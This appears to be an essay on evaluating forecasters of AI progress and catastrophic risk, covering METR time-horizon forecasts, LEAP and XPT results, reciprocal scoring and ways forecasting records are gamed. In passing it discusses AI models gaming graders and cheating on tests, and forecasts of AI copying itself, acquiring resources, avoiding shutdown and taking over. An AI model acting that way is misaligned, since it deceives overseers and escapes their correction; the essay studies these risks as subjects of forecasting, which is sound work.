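Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes revising a forecast after less than two months. In January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the prediction of 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

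Neither guess will be easy to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Cotra had already predicted in March that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the models of late 2026.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific feats, and *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores them early. Cotra gave five of them an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so about five should come true. By mid-August two clearly had. An AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a typical ten-year-old would, and several systems had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Two more arguably had, including a 20% forecast that AI would produce mathematics good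 enough for a top journal. Cotra concludes that feats are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The count alone doesn't show this, since two to four out of an expected five is about on schedule for August. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, but it had not come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts every month. In late 2025, it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that the test had only 15 such problems when the panel answered. GPT-5.2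 had solved five of them, and no earlier model had solved more than one. The experts were still badly wrong, but each problem changes the score by almost seven points, so luck can make a forecaster look very good or very bad.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

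These forecasts are hard to compare with METR's November update. METR's usual time horizon is for 50% success, but LEAP asked about 80%. The tasks have also changed. Early in 2026, before LEAP asked its question, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes. The November update then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

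Growth rates allow a fairer comparison. To go from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 or 3.5 by the end of December, the time horizon must double about every seven months. Newsroom America reports that task lengths doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and that the November update finds some abilities still growing exponentially. If the horizon doubled every four months, Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes would grow to 3.5 hours in about three weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Badly misjudging the growth rate is therefore a serious mistake, while missing the horizon by half an hour is not. On this evidence, both experts and superforecasters on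 the panel in the spring of 2026 still expected AI to improve too slowly.

### The search for the best AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have named its top AI forecasters yet. LEAP is new, and many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. Those that resolve sooner are often about AI test scores, which tend to rise together. A list made now would probably be mostly people who expected fast progress. Some of them would understand AI unusually well, but others would expect fast progress in any year. To tell them apart, the institute needs results from questions that people who always expect fast progress are likely to get wrong, such as how concerned the public will be about AI or how quickly ordinary businesses will adopt it.

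Some LEAP questions are awkward to score because the panel itself decides the answer. In 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. A forecaster can do well on this question by understanding AI or by understanding the other panelists. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report on the panel after an error about a question of this type.

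### Does knowing about AI help?

Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of AI helps more than general forecasting skill in predicting AI progress. Domain experts were much more accurate than superforecasters on AI in the XPT, but less accurate than the professional forecasters in Steinhardt's contests. In the LEAP survey of late 2025, experts and forecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and when they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

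By the spring of 2026 even the gap between superforecasters and experts had shrunk. The median superforecaster expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The institute also compared 264 experts' and superforecasters' 2025 and 2026 ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at eight. The experts raised their average by 0.20 points, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by 0.39. Good general forecasters may underestimate a new technology at first, then correct themselves faster than specialists do. Nobody has scored these long-range forecasts, though, and both groups could be moving towards the wrong answer.

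For a board, the difference between specialists and generalist forecasters matters less than the errors they share. In the XPT, both groups gave low probabilities to things that happened within three years. A director with neither background who simply assumed that recent trends would continue would have had a better record than most participants. General accuracy is also becoming easier to obtain, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several models level with superforecasters. A specialist who tracks their own accuracy may be more useful to a board than an equally accurate generalist, because the specialist can also explain why a trend might not continue.

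### Test scores and real work

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test results often overestimated other measures. In the Metaculus tournament, they predicted more research papers than were published. They also expected public concern to grow more in 2025, when it barely rose. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Revenue was an exception, since even people who expected rapid progress predicted barely half the actual amount.

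The pattern makes it hard to score the boldest forecasts about AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. If the estimate is right, they write, this speed-up has come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They call it "very unexpected". In August, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029, and now all of them think 2027 is likely.

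In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published eleven days later, Naam (2026) argues that the *AI 2027* scenario was wildly optimistic. Naam compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success in the companies' own research. The scenario implied tasks more than 110 times as long. Extrapolations of METR's measure were also too high, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

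Both assessments could be correct. AI can double the speed of research by doing many short jobs quickly, even if it still fails at long and messy ones. METR's own results are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecaster who agreed with *AI 2027* would therefore score well on a question about the speed of research and badly on one about the length of real tasks. Anyone who scores an overseer's predictions has to decide beforehand which of these the overseer needs to get right, and for a vote on releasing a model it may be neither. The questions in the 2025 survey closest to such a vote were about OpenAI's danger ratings, and the median forecaster did slightly worse on them than a coin flip.

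## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whose view of catastrophic AI risk to trust?

Forecasts of AI test scores resolve within a few years, but forecasts of whether AI will wipe out humanity may not resolve until the end of the century. Overseers have to decide long before then whose forecasts to act on. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

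Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the matter. Suppose the year arrives and AI has not caused extinction. The lower view gave this outcome a 99.62% chance and the higher view gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one view over another, is

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent tests of the same kind (1.027¹¹² ≈ 20), and humanity gets only one. Extinction would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher view by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

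Overseers therefore need indirect evidence, and the obvious place to look is accuracy on questions that have already resolved.

### Near-term accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

One purpose of the XPT was to test whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

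This suggests that a board choosing its advisers by near-term accuracy would not end up with people noticeably more worried or more relaxed about AI risk. Without this evidence, both sides of the AI debate might suspect that a forecasting requirement favours their opponents.

The result is much weaker evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. Scores on 38 questions, many of them linked, depend heavily on luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. With 169 people, chance alone can also move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. If skill accounted for only 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 would show up as about 0.15, which could easily go undetected in a sample this size. Many of the questions were also about climate technology, nuclear weapons or bioweapons, and a forecaster's error on the price of hydrogen, for example, is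 little evidence of their judgment about AI.

Even a strong correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk wouldn't have shown which estimates were right. People who assume that little will change do well on most short-term questions, because little usually changes in a short time. The same assumption leads them to give extinction a low probability, so they could have scored well and given low estimates without knowing anything about AI.

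Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a bad score. A more charitable explanation is that these participants expected the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of the next few years. Either way, people who disagree sharply about 2100 may give similar answers about next year, and scoring those answers can't show whose long-run view to trust.

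### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Few old forecasts help, because most are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for example if a government agency stops collecting the data. One useful exception is the set of forecasts from a side project of Tetlock's, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) finally scored in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

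In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people for the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists were more accurate than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better), but did no better on borders (0.097 against 0.092).

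*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same researchers, measures discrimination by how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the others' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, where specialists had no clear advantage even at five years, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

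These results give some support to trusting people's long-range forecasts on a topic if their short-range forecasts on it have been accurate. But the evidence is thin. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The five-year result depends on one event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. Participants answered quickly, on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, the XPT's 0.38% and 3% would both have rounded to zero.

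Tetlock and colleagues also tested how the rankings would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists would have had a larger lead if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, and no lead if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare disaster could therefore have changed which group seemed more trustworthy.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when events have regular causes, but not so regular that everyone can see them. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills and a government that wants one, whereas borders change for many reasons. It is unclear which of these cases an AI catastrophe would resemble. Worried experts often describe a sequence of steps that would lead to catastrophe, and sceptics doubt that the steps would follow from one another.

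### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown answer with other people's forecasts. An organiser divides good forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median. The scores are available within days, even for a question about 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why this could encourage honest effort. In their model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which depends on the size of the prize. The forecaster does best by stating

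f = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at what the others will say, so they should report that estimate. But if everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, both parts of the formula will be too, and the forecasters will agree closely and score highly despite being wrong.

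Reciprocal scoring worked well on short-term questions. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people about ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, that would be known by the end of the month. They scored one group on accuracy, another on how closely its answers matched those of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third not at all. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy.

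The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that people in that experiment predicted a separate panel's answers, so it didn't test two groups predicting each other. A second study did test this, using two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters. The teams predicted how 13 policies, or sets of policies, would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and their forecasts converged.

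Karger, Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if forecasters collude, put in little effort, or ignore information they think the other team lacks. The researchers suggest keeping the teams anonymous, making members explain their reasoning, and using teams so large that someone on the other team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

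None of these measures helps someone who is right when almost everyone else is wrong. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. A person who believed the chance was 60% and knew the superforecasters well would have earned the best reciprocal score by saying about 2%. Ordinary scoring would have rewarded the 60% forecast when AI reached that standard in July 2025. For a question about 2100, that correction will come too late to be useful.

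The XPT already used this kind of scoring for its long-range questions. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, so they would have tended to lose points. That error doesn't show that they misjudged AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to copy. Estimates could converge over the next few tournaments without anyone learning more about the risk.

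### Finding near-term questions that bear on the long run

Another approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's estimates of long-term risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that might happen earlier and would substantially change that probability. They turned the answers into 75 forecast questions.

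Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how their estimate of extinction would change if the event happened and if it didn't. These answers give the expected value of knowing the result. That value is low when a forecaster thinks the event almost impossible, even if it would transform their view. The researchers expressed it as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from knowing whether AI would cause extinction.

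Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. It was 3.55% as informative as certain knowledge. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and one about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

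In these eight people's judgment, a record built on popular AI questions gives almost no evidence of who is right about extinction. An overseer's record would be more relevant if it included questions about harm caused by AI and about whether developers can control their systems. The experts cared a good deal about both topics, but the platforms had given them relatively little attention.

The ninefold gain is less impressive than it sounds because it multiplies a very small number. It also comes from eight people, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and answered many questions quickly. They were predicting how they would change their minds, and may not change them that way when the time comes. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this from 2030. The most informative question, with a value of 6.34%, was about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would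 be ineffective. An overseer who waited for that answer would not learn whom to trust until after the disaster.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts recommended by staff of the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community.

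The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for near-term questions that might bring their views together. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to increased government and public attention to AI risk after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.

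The most useful question they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which is 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points on average. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

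The two groups expected similar things from AI. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They differed most on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

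If the groups disagree mainly about what happens after AI surpasses people, both could forecast the next five years equally well and still disagree widely about catastrophic risk. The institute asks how much we should trust either side about 2100 if that side proves mostly right about 2030, and leaves the question open.

People in adversarial collaborations often keep their original views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the results, whereas the AI participants could only imagine the evidence they might have in 2030.

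### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the estimates guesses, which a government cannot properly use to justify restricting people's freedom.

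Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record doesn't make a forecaster's guesses about catastrophic AI risk trustworthy. They compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If F and G forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score. So a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could still look excellent.

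The figure of a trillion questions assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Let ε be the lowest probability that G will state. The expected gap between their Brier scores is then ε³/3 per question, with a variance of about ε⁴/3, so the gap reaches two standard errors after about 12/ε² questions. For ε = 1%, that is 120,000 questions, or about 1,200 if they all concern events with true probabilities below 1%. A large company could collect that many forecasts of rare technical failures. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would still apply, because skill at predicting server failures may not carry over to predicting extinction.

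In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argues for publishing estimates of the risk because policy debates already rely on unstated ones. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction from AI must think the risk is large enough to matter. Published estimates let people say whether they are more or less worried than others, and why. Karger compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that forecasters have answered since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because regularly published inflation figures show which forecasters were wrong. Karger also concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get good estimates of very small probabilities.

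A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a view about what governments owe their citizens, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

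This argument applies more to a regulator than to a company director. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also think someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so. A board could therefore use a candidate's forecasting record as evidence of their judgment about the next few years of AI progress, without treating it as evidence of their judgment about extinction.

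Some decisions may not depend on the exact probability of catastrophe. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. But a precaution that requires large sacrifices may be worthwhile at 20% and not at 0.12%, so overseers considering one still need to know whose estimate to trust.

### Do superforecasters' misses on AI tests discredit their low estimates?

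Some AI safety researchers would give superforecasters' views on AI risk almost no weight. They argue that a good record deserves trust only in the field where the forecaster earned it, and that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. People who have discussed AI risk with superforecasters also say that many knew little about the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. Defenders reply that the risk depends on regulation, business adoption and government responses as well as technical progress, and that nobody has a proven record across all of these.

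The XPT's four AI test results favour the experts over the superforecasters. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would produce a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1. If they all reflect one judgment about the speed of progress, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. Even that is far stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would be, with its ratio of 1.027 to 1. But the test results are evidence about how fast AI improves, and the two groups may disagree about extinction for other reasons.

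The adversarial collaboration shows that the speed of progress may matter little to a low estimate of risk. The median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, making its arrival certain would raise the sceptic's estimate of the overall risk only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12 divided by 0.9).

The misses matter more if they come from the same assumption as the low estimates of AI risk. Sceptics in the collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made a rapid extinction seem unlikely. That assumption could also explain why superforecasters expected AI to improve so slowly. People who rely on it should probably raise their estimates of AI risk after such large misses, though the misses don't show by how much. Other sceptics think that killing everyone would be very difficult even for an advanced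 AI, and test scores have little bearing on that view.

Not all good forecasters give low estimates. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A board that consults forecasters could therefore get very different estimates depending on whom it asks.

### A warning with a three-year deadline

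Some predictions of catastrophe can be tested long before 2100. Suppose a well-known AI researcher warns of a "high risk" that AI will take over within three years, and the three years pass without a takeover. How much this should count against the researcher depends on what "high" meant. The table compares several readings of "high" with a rival's forecast of 1%.

| Probability meant by "high risk" | Likelihood ratio favouring the rival if no takeover happens | Confidence in the rival's view, starting from 50% |
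|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.95 | 83% |

Three quiet years would barely count against an estimate of 10%, even though most people would consider that a high chance of a takeover, but they would be considerable evidence against an estimate of 80%. If the researcher gave no number, critics could afterwards choose the last row and supporters could choose the first. If a hundred other researchers gave the same warning, the quiet years would still be only one test of their shared view.

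A warning can also help to prevent what it predicts. If developers slow down or improve their safeguards because of it, the absence of a takeover won't show that the danger was small. But if a forecaster can always say that the warning worked, the forecast can never be shown to be wrong. It would help if forecasters gave one probability for a takeover if developers carry on as they are and another if they adopt particular safeguards, like the pair of conditional forecasts a director could write down before a safety test.

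The reasons for a warning may be easier to test than the warning itself. Suppose the researcher worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. An overseer who shares that worry could forecast how often auditors will catch new models cheating on tests over the next year, and whether the rate will rise as models become more capable. If the rate fell steadily, the researcher's reason for expecting a takeover would look weaker well before the three years were up.

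## How can people make a forecasting record look better than their judgment?

When a board seat or a regulator's attention depends on forecasting scores, people have a reason to raise their scores in ways other than forecasting well. Some of these methods are dishonest, but many break no rule, and sensible forecasters use a few of them anyway.

### Choosing easy questions

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by picking ones with nearly certain answers. If each event has a 95% chance of happening and the forecaster says 95%, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. An equally well-informed forecaster who correctly says 50% on even-odds questions scores 0.25. A candidate for a board seat could fill a record with forecasts that no large AI developer will go bankrupt this month and outscore almost anyone who had tried to predict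 something difficult.

Organisers can correct for this by subtracting a crowd forecast's score on the same questions. The crowd would also score about 0.0475 on the easy questions, so the easy record's adjusted score would be about zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes the difficulty-adjusted scores used in ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems and human forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the market price serves as the crowd forecast for those questions.

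A forecaster can still gain by choosing questions carefully. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found that people and AI systems did best relative to the market when its price was close to 50%. The average adjusted score differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the better forecasters, the difference was 0.013. Under this kind of scoring, forecasters would benefit from choosing uncertain questions instead of easy ones.

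A stricter rule requires everyone to answer every question. ForecastBench lists an AI model only if it has answered at least 95% of the questions, and enters 50% for any it skipped. A skipped question then gets a Brier score of 0.25, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that. But answering every question takes a lot of time, which busy people may not have. A director who knows American law well would also have to forecast chip exports and Chinese regulation, and a poor score might only reflect how little time they had.

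### Copying the crowd

Anyone who can see a crowd forecast can submit it as their own. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that Metaculus's crowd forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Someone who copied it on every question would look like one of the site's best forecasters without contributing anything.

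Entrants can score well on ForecastBench by copying market prices, because it shows them a recent price for each of its market questions. On its scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would earn 70.93, and that about three-quarters of leaderboard entries did no better. The institute's own simple AI models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market.

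Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. This suggests copying, but as Dominus notes, resemblance to a price doesn't show how a forecaster arrived at the number. Someone who researched each question independently would also often agree with a good market.

To stop people copying the crowd forecast, an organiser can hide it until they have committed to an answer. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems competing against them. This works in a closed contest, but anybody can look up the market price for many public questions about AI. An organiser can instead give credit only for improving on the crowd, so copying earns none. These improvements are usually small, so detecting them takes many questions. The rule also gives no credit for trusting a well-informed crowd, which is often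 the right thing to do. A director who rejected a good market forecast to look original would be a worse overseer.

### Surviving by luck

If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right (1,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). Suppose that person applies for a job and the other 999 never mention their guesses. The hiring board sees a perfect record, although the applicant's chance of getting the next ten right is still 1 in 1,024.

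One person can make their record look better than their judgment by forecasting from several accounts and later presenting only one that did well. Because so many questions about AI depend on the overall pace of progress, two accounts may be enough, one predicting fast progress on everything and the other predicting slow progress.

AI companies can openly make many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected one of the many systems tested to pass the human benchmark eventually "by chance". Dominus calculated how many entries would seem to beat the market price by luck. Of 527 entries, 437 were clearly less accurate than the price. If the other 90 were exactly as accurate as the price, a test that wrongly rates 2.5% of such entries as better would pick out about two, and it did pick out two. However, these were the superforecasters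 and a system from the company Cassi AI, and other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so luck is a less likely explanation than if Dominus had found them by searching all 527.

A board can apply the same principle by naming its candidates first and counting only the forecasts they make afterwards, but it must then wait months for the questions to resolve. It could instead ask candidates to register every account before they start, but unless the platform checks identities, dishonest candidates could leave some accounts out.

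### Exaggerating to win a contest

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself, but in a contest they care about beating one another. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that someone who wants to beat a rival should usually push their forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Ann believes an event has an 80% chance, and Bob believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, but this doesn't matter to her if only the winner gets a prize.

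Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Landgraf modelled what the other competitors were likely to submit as well as who would win each game, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A forecaster who is far better than the rest can improve their chance of winning a contest by hedging, which means moving their forecasts towards everyone else's. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this is true however many questions there are, although many organisers assume that honesty becomes the best strategy once a contest has enough. Suppose a contest has 21 questions, and Ann knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening. Bob says 50% every time. If Ann says 70%, she wins if at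 least 13 of the events happen, which has an 85% chance. If she says 60%, she needs only 12, and her chance of winning rises to 93%.

Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive and should gamble on extreme probabilities, like a losing team taking long shots near the end of a game. A contest can therefore pick the right winner while encouraging almost everyone to misstate their beliefs. However, Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and neither knows much about what the other will forecast.

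Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a single winner without using chance can always make honesty the one best strategy. They propose a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. With two contestants, each has a 50% chance of winning, plus half the amount by which their Brier score is lower than the other's. If Ann honestly says 80%, Bob says 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so Bob has a 51.5% chance of winning. Exaggerating doesn't help in this lottery, because a person's chance of winning depends directly on their Brier score, which is best on average when they report what they believe.

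One draw is hardly better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. If the questions are independent, the organiser can hold a draw for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. With enough questions, the winner will almost certainly be the most accurate forecaster. Shareholders might still dislike having a director chosen partly by lottery.

A board can remove most of the incentive for candidates to gamble on their forecasts by considering their scores without promising the seat to the highest scorer. A pass mark would bring that incentive back for a candidate just short of it with a few questions left.

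### Claiming hits from old statements

People without a scored record often point to things they said years ago that came true. They choose which statements to mention, and if a statement was vague, they can also choose what it meant. An online argument over Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, shows how hard it is to settle such claims afterwards.

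A critic complained that Yudkowsky claimed to have anticipated events well while keeping his forecasts too vague to score. By a forecasting track record, the critic meant a long series of scored predictions like those on Metaculus. Yudkowsky had also said that he came out ahead in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. The critic thought the evidence was more mixed and linked to a list of Yudkowsky's statements that looked wrong in hindsight.

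A defender of Yudkowsky accused the critic of a double standard, arguing that unscored statements couldn't give Yudkowsky a bad forecasting record if they couldn't give him a good one. The defender added that hardly anyone else in the field had a scored record, and that even a hundred forecasts of AI test results over ten years would provide only perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on advanced AI to trust, because Yudkowsky had never claimed to be able to predict such progress. The critic replied that people who advertise their successes invite others to mention their failures, and that otherwise nobody could challenge a pundit whose predictions were too vague to score.

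The critic was right that a "track record" should count misses as well as hits. But a critic's list of misses is as selective as an admirer's list of hits, and neither shows how often Yudkowsky was right. Both sides agreed that explicit probabilities from those years would have been useful.

A public tracker of the kind proposed for AI could help if neutral moderators decided what each statement meant before checking what happened. But a board would usually do better to disregard a candidate's unscored claims and ask for new forecasts.

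### Forecasting what one controls or already knows

Forecasters sometimes have power over the outcomes they predict. Several questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey depended on OpenAI's own danger ratings, and one lapsed when OpenAI dropped the category. Epoch AI reports that some participants took into account the company's incentive to understate the risks. A director of OpenAI would be able to act on such an incentive.

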